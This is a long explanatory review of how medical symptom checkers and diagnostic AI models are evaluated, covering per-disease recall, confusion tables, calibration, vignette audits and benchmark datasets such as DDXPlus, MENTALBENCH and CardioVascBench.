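**Recall for each disease** shows which diseases the system misses. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, advises also reporting results for each class, because a multi-class total can hide poor results for one class. The evaluator has to count only first-place diagnoses, because System P lists strep in its first three for every strep patient. The test also needs enough cases of each disease. System P put strep first for none of the 20 strep patients, which is strong evidence of failure, with a 95% interval for recall of 0 to 17%. If it had put strep first for 12 of the 20, the interval would be 36 to 81%, which is too wide to be much use.

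Nishibayashi, Kanazawa and Yamada (2025), in *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers*, estimate that developers need more than 100 vignettes per disease to measure recall to within about 0.1. All three work for Ubie, which makes a symptom checker. Instead of paying doctors to write the cases, they generated 100 artificial patients for each of eight diseases from a public database of symptoms, then checked the results against feedback from real users. One past update to Ubie's program had cut top-8 recall for lupus by 0.373, and the artificial patients predicted a fall of 0.258. If lupus made up 0.5% of a test set, the real fall would have lowered overall top-8 accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The method worked well for the five diseases whose database entries recorded how often each symptom occurs, but it was unreliable for the other three. For multiple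 sclerosis, it predicted a slight fall in recall, but recall rose by 0.191.

A table of the most confused pairs shows which disease the system named instead. It lists only the largest off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix, so it stays short even when the full matrix has thousands of cells. For System P, strep named as viral sore throat would head the table with 20 cases. The other 80 errors are spread over 56 cells, with one or two in each. The table should also give the share of patients with the disease who were misclassified this way, because 20 errors out of 20 is a different problem from 20 out of 2,000.

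**Pairwise accuracy** measures how well a system distinguishes two particular diseases. The evaluator takes only patients who have one of the two and checks which the system ranked higher, even if a third disease is at the top of the list. But System P scores 90% on this measure by always ranking the more common disease higher. Calculating accuracy separately for each disease and averaging the two results corrects for this. System P gets 100% for viral sore throat and 0% for strep, so its average is 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

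Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a system lacked the information it needed or failed to use it. *MENTALBENCH* (2026), a set of artificial psychiatric cases, separates these failures by testing pairs of similar disorders both with and without the evidence that would decide between them. The correct answer is to name both disorders when the evidence is missing and only one when it is included. GPT-5.1 got 22% of the cases without this evidence exactly right and 70% of the cases with it, because it tended to commit to one disorder either way. The small open model Qwen 3 8B got 55% and 3%, because it tended to name several. A test with only one kind of case would have made one of these models look much better than it was.

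**Weights for dangerous misses** show how much harm the errors might do. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates this with a second table, the same shape as the confusion matrix, that gives a weight to each kind of error. Suppose that showing a strep patient "viral" has a weight of 10 and any other error has a weight of 1. System P's errors then total 80 + 200 = 280, and System Q's total 80. Always putting strep first would total 80 + 180 = 260, less than System P. In this example the best order reverses once a missed strep case has more than nine times the weight of a false alarm. Nine is probably too high for a sore throat and far too low for a heart attack. Reasonable doctors may choose different weights, so the evaluator should publish them with the score.

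**Calibrated probabilities** show how far to trust the ranking. A system is calibrated if, for example, the diseases it gives a 10% chance are present about 10% of the time. If System P showed "viral 90%, strep 10%" to all 200 patients, it would be calibrated, since 20 of them had strep. If it showed "viral 99%, strep 1%", only two should have had it. The ranking and every top-k score are the same in both cases, but a patient might reasonably ask for a swab after the first and not after the second. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with three sets of predictions that separate sick from healthy people equally well, although one is well calibrated, one is too cautious and one is overconfident. Calibration is not enough by itself, because System P can give everyone with a sore throat the same correct 10% chance of strep without identifying which of them have it.

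## Audits with written test cases

Most accuracy figures for symptom checkers come from audits, in which researchers put the same vignettes through several programs and count how often the reference diagnosis appears. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) set the pattern in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They tried 45 vignettes on 23 free symptom checkers. The vignettes covered 15 emergencies (such as a clot in the lung), 15 problems that needed a doctor less urgently (such as a middle-ear infection), and 15 that people could treat at home (such as a cold). Some programs gave no diagnoses or could not handle every case, which left 770 results to score. The reference diagnosis came first in 34% of them and among the first 20 entries in 58%.

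Semigran and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 37% around the 34% figure, which is what 770 independent trials would produce. But the results came from only 45 vignettes, and several programs probably fail on the same hard ones. A new set of 45 vignettes could well have given a figure outside that interval.

In 2016, Semigran and a partly different team gave the same vignettes to 234 doctors through Human Dx, an online platform for solving medical cases. Healio's *Physicians 'vastly outperform' online symptom checkers in diagnostic accuracy* (2016) reports that the doctors put the reference diagnosis first 72.1% of the time, compared with 34% for the symptom checkers. The doctors had it among their first three diagnoses 84.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the symptom checkers. About half of the doctors were in specialist training. According to Harvard Medical School's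 *Doc Versus Machine*, at least 20 doctors solved each case, and the gap was widest for severe and uncommon diseases.

The doctors had a clear advantage because they read complete vignettes, whereas many symptom checkers have to ask for the facts. Baker and colleagues, the Babylon team, objected that this made the comparison unfair and unrealistic.

### Later audits

Other researchers repeated the design with different programs and cases. Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, tested programs available in Australia, and Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, did the same in Britain. Gilbert and colleagues (2020) used a larger set of 200 vignettes. Peven, Wickham and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, report that the programs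 in Gilbert's study had a top-1 accuracy of 26%, against 71% for general practitioners.

| Audit | Programs that named diseases | Vignettes | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Longest list scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semigran and colleagues | 19 | 45 | 34% | 51% | – | 58% (first 20) |
| Hill and colleagues | 27 | 48 | 36% | 52% | – | 58% (first 10) |
| Gilbert and colleagues | 8 | 200 | 26% | – | 41% | – |
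| Ceney and colleagues | 9 | 50 | 38% | – | 51% | 54% (whole list) |

In their review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy varied between systems but was generally low. A review by Wallace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, with top-1 accuracy of 19 to 38% across studies and top-3 accuracy of 33 to 58%. However, both ends of the top-1 range come from studies of patients rather than vignettes. The 19% comes from 34 patients with inflammatory arthritis, and the 38% from 214 low-priority patients in an emergency department.

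These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Of the 15 symptom checkers that gave triage advice in the 2015 audit, Schmieding and colleagues could find only eight in 2020. They ran the original 45 vignettes through 14 programs that offered diagnoses, and found a median top-1 accuracy of 45.5% and a median top-10 accuracy of 71.1%. Six of the seven programs in both audits had improved at top-1. But the vignettes had been public for five years, and Schmieding and colleagues warn that developers may have trained their programs on them. This concern is stronger for current language models, whose training text may well include the cases and their answers.

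### Why one program gets several scores

WebMD's symptom checker had a top-1 accuracy of 36% on Semigran's vignettes, 53% on Hill's and 21% on Gilbert's, according to Wallace and colleagues. On the 400 vignettes from Avey's study, it was about 25%. Updates to the program may explain some of the variation, but Hill and Gilbert both published in 2020, so much of it must come from the cases and from how the researchers ran the tests.

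The choice of k is the easiest of these effects to see. In the Semigran and Hill audits, counting the first three entries instead of only the first raised accuracy by about 16 or 17 percentage points, and counting the first 10 or 20 added only six or seven more. A long list can still raise the headline figure a great deal. In *Ubie Symptom Checker*, Taylor and Nishibayashi (2024) tested their own company's program and reported accuracies of 29.3% for top-1, 63.4% for top-5 and 71.6% for top-10, but their abstract gives only the two higher figures.

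Some testers avoid choosing a single k. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies*, a correct first diagnosis earned three points, a correct second two, and a correct third one. The average score per case is the sum of top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracy. It is higher when the correct diagnosis is ranked higher, but a reader can't recover the three accuracies from it.

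### Which cases count

Many symptom checkers don't cover every disease, so testers have to decide how to handle the cases they leave out. Baker and colleagues tested Babylon's program on 30 of Semigran's 45 vignettes, excluding children's illnesses, skin conditions and tetanus, which it did not cover. The program put the reference diagnosis first in 21 of the 30 cases (70.0%) and among the first three in 29 (96.7%). Counting the 15 excluded cases as failures would lower these scores to 46.7% and 64.4%.

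With only 30 cases, chance can also shift the scores a lot. The 95% interval is about 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30 and about 52% to 83% for 21 out of 30. The three doctors who took the same test averaged 75.3% at top-1 and 90.3% at top-3, both within the program's corresponding intervals. So the test can't show whether the program or the doctors did better.

Taylor and Nishibayashi scored Ubie on 328 of Avey's 400 vignettes and compared its top-5 accuracy of 63.4% with the 72.9% that Hammoud's three doctors achieved on all 400. Over the full set, Ubie would have scored 52%, close to WebMD's 50% and far below Ada's 76%. Ubie can't name the excluded diseases, and users have no way of knowing this. The diseases include cholera and brucellosis, which few users will have, but also styes, sciatica and rotator cuff injuries.

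Both ways of counting are legitimate. Excluding out-of-scope cases measures how well the program handles the diseases it covers, while counting them as failures measures how often somebody with an unknown illness will get the right answer. Hammoud did both. K Health, which would not accept patients under 18, had a top-1 accuracy of about 28% over all 400 vignettes and 32% over those it could attempt.

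Babylon reported a top-1 accuracy of 70% for its symptom checker, while Hammoud, who founded a competitor, reported about 2%. Hammoud's testers got a list from Babylon for only 34 of the 400 vignettes, and about nine of those lists had the reference diagnosis first. The versions tested were more than three years apart, and each company had an interest in the result.

An audit can also use the wrong denominator by accident. Three of the 12 programs that Ceney and colleagues tested gave only triage advice, but they divided the number of correct diagnoses by all 548 completed runs. If that total includes runs from the triage-only programs, the nine programs that named diseases had a top-1 accuracy closer to 50% than 38%.

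### Who enters the symptoms

The person who enters a vignette into a symptom checker affects the result. Hill and colleagues had one investigator enter only the main complaint and core symptoms, in lay language. Schmieding's team used a research assistant with no clinical training and wrote rules for questions the vignette didn't answer. Hammoud used three doctors, arguing that a layperson can't sensibly answer a question that the vignette leaves open.

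Having doctors answer the program's questions creates another problem. If a vignette describes a heart attack, the program may ask whether the pain spreads to the jaw, which the vignette doesn't mention. A doctor who has recognised the heart attack will probably answer yes. The program then receives a clue that came from the doctor's diagnosis, and that clue helps distinguish a heart attack from heartburn.

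Peven and colleagues guarded against this. The doctors who entered their vignettes did not know which disease each case was meant to test, and they followed a fixed rule when a vignette didn't mention a symptom. If the vignette's template covered the symptom, they answered "no". If it didn't, they answered "I don't know" where the program allowed that.

In Baker's role-play test, each vignette separated what the patient would volunteer from what the patient would reveal only if asked directly. A program therefore had to ask the right question to learn the deciding fact, which makes role play a better test for similar diseases than pasting in a complete case.

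In Ubie's test, a language model translated each vignette into the program's symptom codes, without any conversation, and an engineer and a doctor checked the translation. On average, the program received 9.1 findings that were present and 14.3 that were absent, including examination results such as a fast heartbeat. A real user would probably supply much less. Taylor and Nishibayashi point out that on the website, the symptoms a person reports determine how many absent symptoms they can enter.

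Asking more questions may mainly improve the order of the list. Among the programs that Ceney and colleagues tested, the most accurate asked about 46 questions per case and had a top-1 accuracy of 72%, while the least accurate asked about 10 and had a top-1 accuracy of 22%. The number of questions accounted for 71% of the variation in top-1 accuracy but only 31% of the variation in top-5 accuracy. This is weak evidence because the study tested so few programs. In Hammoud's audit, K Health, Buoy and Avey each asked about 25 questions, yet Avey's top-1 accuracy was more than twice that of either of the others.

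### Seven scores for six symptom checkers

Hammoud's audit of Avey and five competitors reports the widest set of scores. Three of the company's doctors compiled the 400 vignettes, largely from examination and training material. Seven outside doctors reviewed them, and each vignette needed approval from at least five to be included. Common diseases were the subject of 222 vignettes, and less common ones of 178. Three doctors, one of whom had also reviewed the vignettes, entered the cases into the symptom checkers. Three others, who had no other role in the study, diagnosed the cases without looking anything up.

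All the authors worked for Avey, and the outside doctors came from their professional networks. But the authors published every vignette and a screenshot of every result, so anyone can check their counting.

The figures below are percentages over all 400 vignettes. Those for the five competitors follow from the relative differences that Hammoud reports.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | List recall | List precision | List F1 | nDCG |
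|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avey | 67.5 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 54.6 | 76.6 |
| Ada | 54.2 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 44.1 | 50.2 | 63.2 |
| K Health | 27.8 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 34.8 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Buoy | 26.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| WebMD | 24.5 | 40.7 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 39.6 |
| Babylon | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Three doctors (average) | 61.2 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 55.3 | 61.2 |

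Avey ranks first on six of the seven scores, and Ada leads on precision by less than half a point. Babylon is last on all seven. The order of the three programs in the middle depends on the score. WebMD is third on top-3, top-5, recall and nDCG, but fifth on top-1 and precision. Some of this variation is noise, since the three programs are within two points of each other on top-3. The differences on top-5 and precision are larger, and they suggest that WebMD gives longer lists, which include more of the right diseases but also more wrong ones.

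How the doctors rank depends even more on the metric. Avey beat their average by 17 points on top-5 accuracy but trailed it by 26 on precision, and the two F1 scores were almost equal. The ranking also depends on the doctor, as their individual top-1 accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 72.5%, which was higher than Avey's.

These averages don't show whether the errors were concentrated in similar diseases. The vignettes include some pairs that could test this, such as stable angina, in which chest pain comes predictably with effort, and unstable angina, an emergency in which the pain becomes unpredictable. But each has only four cases, and even a program that got all four right would have a 95% interval of about 51 to 100% for its accuracy. Hammoud's matching rule also accepted a "directly related disease", so a program that named one kind of angina for the other might have been counted as correct.

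### Weak results inside an average

A breakdown by group can reveal what the average conceals, even when there are too few cases to score each disease. Ceney and colleagues split their results by urgency:

| Urgency of the case | Completed runs | Top-1 | Top-5 | Anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 181 | 30.9% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Urgent | 118 | 33.9% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Non-urgent | 76 | 38.2% | 52.6% | 55.3% |
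| Self-care | 173 | 47.1% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| All | 548 | 37.7% | 51.0% | 54.2% |

The correct disease was missing from the list in 97 of the 181 emergency runs. The overall top-1 accuracy of 37.7% overstates accuracy on emergencies, where a mistake is most dangerous, and it would rise if the test contained fewer such cases. If one case in ten had been an emergency and the rest suitable for self-care, the same programs would have scored about 45%.

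Hill and colleagues also found that top-1 accuracy was lowest for emergencies, at 27%, though it was little higher for self-care cases, at 32%. It differed more between common diseases (42%) and uncommon ones (4%). Extending the list to ten entries raised accuracy for uncommon diseases to just 8%. Only seven of the 48 vignettes described an uncommon disease, so these cases lowered overall top-1 accuracy by six points, to 36%.

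One of Hill's examples was a heart attack with chest pain, sweating and breathlessness. A symptom checker from the American Association of Retired Persons found no possible cause for the three symptoms together. When the investigator entered chest pain alone, it listed 51 diagnoses, with heart attack second. The shorter entry would have counted as a success under top-3 scoring, even though the program had missed the heart attack when given all three symptoms.

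### Three checkers for diseases that resemble each other

Peven and colleagues tested symptom checkers for diseases that are hard to tell apart. Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, had built a separate checker for each of three conditions: endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it; fibroids, which are benign tumours of the womb; and polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder that often causes irregular periods. Endometriosis and fibroids can both cause pain and bleeding between periods, and some people have both.

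Each program reported whether or not the symptoms strongly matched its condition. Doctors wrote 24 vignettes per condition, and a separate panel of three decided the correct answer for each by majority vote. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the program correctly clears.

| Condition | Cases found | Recall | Non-cases cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endometriosis | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 11 of 13 | 84.6% |
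| Fibroids | 11 of 13 | 84.6% | 9 of 11 | 81.8% |
| PCOS | 12 of 12 | 100% | 9 of 12 | 75.0% |

The specificity figures are much less impressive than they look because of the small samples and the choice of non-cases. The 95% interval for 9 out of 12 is about 47 to 91%. Peven and colleagues intended to include conditions with similar symptoms, such as absent periods and thyroid disorders, but the diagnoses they name for the non-cases are urinary tract infection, thrush, pregnancy and functional constipation. Some of these share a symptom with the target disease, but none is as similar to endometriosis as fibroids are.

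Because the vignettes included 11 people with endometriosis and 13 with fibroids, the testers could have run a harder test by putting each group through the other condition's checker. Peven and colleagues report no such test, so their results can't show whether the endometriosis checker distinguishes endometriosis from other conditions that cause pain in roughly the same area.

Endometriosis would also be much less common among ordinary users than in the test, where about half of the cases had it. If 10% of users had endometriosis, the low end of Peven and colleagues' range, only 37% of the people flagged by a checker with these scores would have the disease, compared with 82% in the test.

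### Can vignettes test similar diseases?

With vignettes, an evaluator can give every program the same case and include as many rare or dangerous diseases as necessary. But most existing vignettes come from teaching and examination material, where a question needs one defensible answer. The author usually has to include the detail that settles the diagnosis, such as the swollen glands in a case of strep throat.

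Testers can make the set even easier by removing ambiguous cases. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* used Semigran's 45 vignettes except for three with no single diagnosis and 12 with no examination or test results. Those 12 are the closest to what a person at home could report. Hill and colleagues kept vignettes for conditions with similar symptoms but sometimes accepted several answers as correct. This is fair to a program that can't order a test, but it counts confusing one accepted disease with another as a success.

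Some vignettes are unclear. Peven and colleagues cite an audit by El-Osta and others in which three general practitioners' first diagnoses matched the vignette's intended answer only 32.4% of the time. When doctors disagree with the answer key this often, a program's answer that is marked wrong may still be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous case.

The wrong answers themselves would help to settle such questions, but audits tend to publish only how many there were. Someone could use Hammoud's screenshots to count which diseases each program put first by mistake, but with so few cases per disease, the count could rarely show how often a program confuses two particular diseases.

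Vignettes written for the purpose can do better. *MENTALBENCH*, for example, pairs psychiatric cases with and without the deciding evidence, whereas an ordinary set of textbook cases would contain mostly the version with it. Another approach is to start from mistakes that people have already made. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used vignettes based on real cases that had reached regulators because somebody had given the wrong triage advice, and the symptom checker it tested gave the right advice in 91% of them. A similar set for diagnosis could use patients whose doctors first diagnosed heartburn and later found a heart attack.

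## Tests on a fixed list of diseases

Audits with vignettes cover many diseases but have only a few cases of each, so they rarely show which diseases a program confuses. Machine-learning researchers usually work with fewer diseases and more cases of each. Every case in their dataset has one label from a fixed list, often of a few dozen diseases, and they train a program called a classifier to predict the label from the symptoms. They then test it on cases held back from training, typically a fifth of the total, and calculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

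A classifier can only name diseases on the list, so every answer is either right or wrong, and nobody has to decide whether "acid reflux" is close enough to "heartburn". Each kind of error also has its own cell in the confusion matrix. With enough cases of each disease, this is the most direct way to see which diseases a system confuses. But the matrix is only as realistic as the cases, and many of these datasets contain no real patients.

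### Cases made from symptom tables

One widely used dataset, a table on the data-sharing website Kaggle, has 41 diseases, 120 rows for each, and a column for each of about 130 symptoms. Each row appears to come from a short list of the disease's typical symptoms, with one or two left out at random. Only about 300 of the 4,920 rows are distinct. If a researcher holds back a fifth of the rows at random for testing, nearly all of them have exact copies in the data used to train the classifier.

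The cases are still unrealistic without the copies. The table lists chest pain, breathlessness, sweating and vomiting for a heart attack. For reflux, the cause of heartburn, it lists chest pain, vomiting, acidity, stomach pain, a cough and mouth ulcers. Sweating or acidity alone can therefore separate two diseases that experienced doctors can't always tell apart from the patient's history.

Suppose that half of a group of patients have strep throat and half have a viral sore throat. Fever, swollen glands and a sudden start each occur, independently, in 80% of the strep patients. If the table lists these symptoms only under strep, any one of them is enough to identify it. A classifier then misses only the strep patients with none of the three symptoms, who make up 0.2³ = 0.8% of the strep group, so it is right for 99.6% of all patients.

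If each symptom also occurs in 30% of the viral patients, no classifier using only these three symptoms can do better than answering "strep" when at least two are present. This rule is right for 89.6% of strep patients and 78.4% of viral ones, so its accuracy is 84%. A near-perfect score on generated cases may therefore mean only that whoever made the table left out the symptoms the diseases share.

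### CLIN-LLM and its five errors

Symptom2Disease, which appeared on Kaggle in 2023, describes symptoms in sentences instead of columns. It contains 1,200 short descriptions, 50 for each of 24 diseases. All 24 are also in the 41-disease table, including the unusual entry "dimorphic hemorrhoids", so the names probably come from there.

Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *CLIN-LLM*, used this dataset to build the diagnostic part of a system that also suggests treatments. They call the descriptions clinical cases but don't explain who wrote them. They fine-tuned BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers, on 960 descriptions and tested it on the other 240, ten for each disease. It got 235 right, and its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were all 98%.

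Hasan and colleagues write that 21 of the 24 diseases had perfect scores, but their table shows only 19 with all ten cases right. The classifier missed one case each of asthma, chickenpox, dengue, impetigo and migraine. The precision figures imply that its wrong answers were acne, arthritis, chickenpox, common cold and dengue, once each. Hasan and colleagues blame overlapping symptoms and give chickenpox and impetigo as their example. Both cause skin sores, but chickenpox is viral, while impetigo is bacterial and needs antibiotics.

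These results give only a rough indication of where the classifier struggles. Each disease has ten cases, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of about 70%. Most of the 24 diseases are also easy to tell apart, for example varicose veins and urinary tract infection.

The list also lacks some of the similar pairs that Hasan and colleagues worry about. It includes neither COVID-19 nor influenza, and its single label for pneumonia doesn't separate bacterial from viral cases. It does include dengue and typhoid, another pair they mention, and the classifier found nine of ten cases of dengue and all ten of typhoid.

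CLIN-LLM classifies each description several times with random parts of the network switched off, and sends the case to a human if the answers vary too much. This happened in 18% of cases, which would be about 43 of the 240. The paper does not report how many of the five errors were among them.

Other teams have done as well or better on such data. Hasan and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached 99.0% accuracy on Symptom2Disease, and report 92.3% for GPT-5 without special training on the dataset. Their own classifier's accuracy fell to 91–94% on three other datasets.

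### A chatbot with perfect top-3 accuracy

*Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* describes a GPT-4o chatbot that also had a fixed list of diseases and reached a top-3 accuracy of 100%. The 14 diseases were malaria, tuberculosis, dengue, hepatitis B, viral fever, COVID-19, asthma, reflux, irritable bowel syndrome, iron-deficiency anaemia, acute diarrhoea, migraine, depression and anxiety disorders. The developers used ChatGPT to generate 84 artificial patients, apparently six for each disease. The chatbot asked each patient about symptoms and compared the answers with stored descriptions of the diseases.

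The symptom checker ranked the right disease first for 76 of the 84 patients, or 90%. All eight misses were in the three diseases with the least distinctive symptoms. It missed one of six malaria cases, three of six hepatitis B cases and four of six viral fever cases.

The developers measured the overlap between two diseases by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the number that either one has. Viral fever and COVID-19 had the highest score, 0.53, and were the only pair on the list with strongly overlapping symptoms. The chatbot got all six COVID-19 cases right but only two of the six viral fevers. It may have tended to answer COVID-19 for both, but the paper doesn't report which diseases it named for the four viral fevers it missed.

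Naive Bayes, an old and much simpler method that works from word frequencies, did almost as well as the chatbot. It got 74 of the 84 cases right, though its F1 was slightly higher, at 0.864 compared with 0.861.

The perfect top-3 score also depended on long conversations. The chatbot normally kept asking until the patient had confirmed eight symptoms or it had asked 20 questions. When the developers lowered the number of symptoms, both scores fell:

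| Confirmed symptoms required | Average questions | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 14.6 | 82% | 90% |
| 6 | 18.3 | 88% | 94% |
| 8 | 19.7 | 90% | 100% |

An artificial patient will answer 20 questions, but a real user may not. The Fitbit user typed "Fatigue" and then "Headache". Based on this evidence, a system that stopped after those two symptoms would often leave the right disease off its list, even with only 14 diseases to choose from.

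### DDXPlus and its reference lists

*DDXPlus* (2022) is a far larger dataset, and its diseases are more alike. All 49 involve a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. The dataset holds 1,292,579 artificial patients, 134,529 of them for testing, according to *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the data. The test set averages about 2,700 patients per disease, enough to measure precisely how often almost any disease is mistaken for another. Evaluators often draw smaller samples, such as the 730 cases Lim and colleagues used for their work on near-misses.

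DDXPlus generated its patients from a medical knowledge base. For each patient, it picked a disease, an age and a sex, then drew symptoms and medical history to match. Next, it gave the patient's details to a commercial rule-based diagnosis program, which returned a list of possible diseases with probabilities. DDXPlus used this as the reference list and dropped any patient whose disease was missing from it.

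Each patient therefore has two possible right answers, the true disease and the reference list, and the dataset comes with scores for both. List precision, recall and F1 compare the system's list with the reference list. Two other scores measure whether the true disease comes first and whether it appears anywhere on the system's list.

Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, show how far these scores can differ. They tested several programs that could ask each patient up to 30 questions, and trained most of them twice, once to predict the true disease and once to reproduce the reference list. CASANDE was their own program, and AARLC and BED were earlier ones. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

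| Program | Training target | Questions | True disease first | True disease listed | List F1 | Severe-disease score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASANDE | True disease | 19.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 30.8 | 10.6 |
| CASANDE | Reference list | 19.7 | 69.7 | 99.8 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| AARLC | True disease | 6.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 31.3 | 11.0 |
| AARLC | Reference list | 25.8 | 75.4 | 99.9 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| BED | None needed | 5.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 10.8 |

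The programs trained to predict the true disease put it first for about 99% of patients but had a list F1 of only about 31%. If the reference list has six diseases and a program names only the true one, its precision is 1/1, its recall is 1/6 and its F1 is 29%. Programs trained to copy the reference list had a much higher F1, but their top-1 accuracy fell to around 70%, mainly because the reference list does not always put the true disease first. Fansi Tchango and colleagues therefore regard top-1 accuracy as irrelevant for these programs.

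BED's result suggests that even these similar diseases are easy to separate when the patients are artificial. BED used figures for how often each symptom occurs with each disease, and picked the right one of 49 respiratory and throat complaints 99.5% of the time after an average of between five and six questions. No doctor could match that with real patients, many of whom would need a swab or an X-ray. Yet the rule-based program that wrote the reference lists gave several possible diseases for the same patients.

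Whether the true disease appears anywhere on the list is the least informative of these scores. Every program in the table got at least 99%, and a program that copied the reference list perfectly would get 100%, because DDXPlus excludes patients whose disease was missing from that list. List F1 separates the programs, but it measures agreement with lists produced by another program, so CASANDE's 94.2% doesn't show that a doctor would have written the same lists.

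### Ruling severe diseases in and out

The score in the last column of the table is meant to capture the errors that matter most. Fansi Tchango and colleagues calculated it as the harmonic mean of two rates. The rule-in rate is the share of severe diseases on the reference list that the program also lists. The rule-out rate is the share of severe diseases not on that list that the program leaves off.

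A program that names only one disease rules out nearly everything but rules in very little. If its rule-out rate is 99% and its rule-in rate is 6%, the harmonic mean is 11%. The programs in the table scored about that when they were trained to predict only the true disease. CASANDE's harmonic mean was 73.9% after it learned from the reference lists.

In a test that included heartburn and heart attacks, the severe-disease score would penalise a program for leaving a possible heart attack off its list, even if the patient turned out to have heartburn. Top-k accuracy doesn't count that omission. But the severe-disease score doesn't depend on order, so a list with heartburn first and heart attack second would get full marks.

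### Cases written around the overlap

Most datasets so far leave out much of the overlap between diseases, but *MENTALBENCH* deliberately includes it. It uses a network of 23 disorders, their symptoms and the rules that separate them, built with a psychiatrist from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. One rule distinguishes schizoaffective disorder from major depression by whether psychotic symptoms persist on their own for at least two weeks. Three language models used the network to write 24,750 cases. Two experts rated a sample of 220 for natural language, diagnostic validity and realism, with average ratings between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5.

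There are four kinds of case:

- 1,725 are complete clinical summaries, like a page from a medical chart.
- 3,450 are in the patient's own words, fragmented and selective, but with enough evidence for a diagnosis.
- 6,525 fit two disorders equally well, because the fact that would separate them is missing. The right answer is to name both.
- 13,050 include that fact, so only one disorder is right.

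Each question offers four disorders to choose from, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right. These are the percentages for some of the 22 models:

| Model | Chart summary | Patient's words | Deciding fact missing | Deciding fact given | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0 | 88.5 | 9.0 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
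| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85.3 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.7 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 2.5 | 33.1 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Most were good at recognising a disorder from a full summary, and the larger ones did almost as well from the patient's own account. Scores dropped when two disorders were involved, and the models that did best when given the deciding fact tended to do worst without it.

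The overall score mostly rewards committing to one disorder, because more than half of the cases include the deciding fact. If the four kinds of case counted equally, GPT-5.1 would come first with 69.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would drop from first to fourth with 68.8%, only 0.6 points behind.

An extra experiment helps to explain the errors. On the cases that included the deciding fact, all the models tested did well when told to choose only one answer, but much worse when they had to decide how many disorders to name. They could pick the best answer but were poor at judging whether the evidence ruled out the second. A test of top-1 accuracy would miss this weakness because it always asks for one answer.

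The errors on cases with a single right answer fell into two clusters. Among the depressive disorders, models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, and with bipolar disorder. They also had trouble recognising persistent depressive disorder, probably because it differs from major depression mainly in how long the symptoms have lasted. In the other cluster, they mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features.

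These confusions could do harm. For example, antidepressants are a usual treatment for major depression, but taken alone they can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder.

### Confusion in real hospital records

A different problem with real records is that their labels can overlap. In *CardioVascBench*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 systems to give the discharge diagnoses of 1,088 patients, using records from the cardiology department of one Chinese hospital. The systems answered in free text, and software matched their answers to the recorded diagnoses, which Kong and colleagues had standardised with a common set of disease codes. The records included examination findings and reports on the heart's electrical activity, so the systems had far more information than a symptom checker would. Even so, the highest top-1 accuracy was 47.1%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose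 top-3 accuracy was 55.6%.

Kong and colleagues drew confusion matrices for three systems, covering the ten most common diagnoses. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, made errors scattered across many diagnoses. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, made a narrower range of errors but kept confusing clinically similar conditions. Lingshu-7B made fewer errors of both kinds when combined with a program that looked up heart disease in a database and in treatment guidelines.

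A cleaner confusion matrix did not always come with higher accuracy. Across all 1,088 patients, Lingshu-7B had a top-1 accuracy of 24.7%, lower than the general model's 29.2%. The added program raised Lingshu-7B's accuracy to 43.9%, but its first-ranked diagnosis was still wrong for more than half of the patients.

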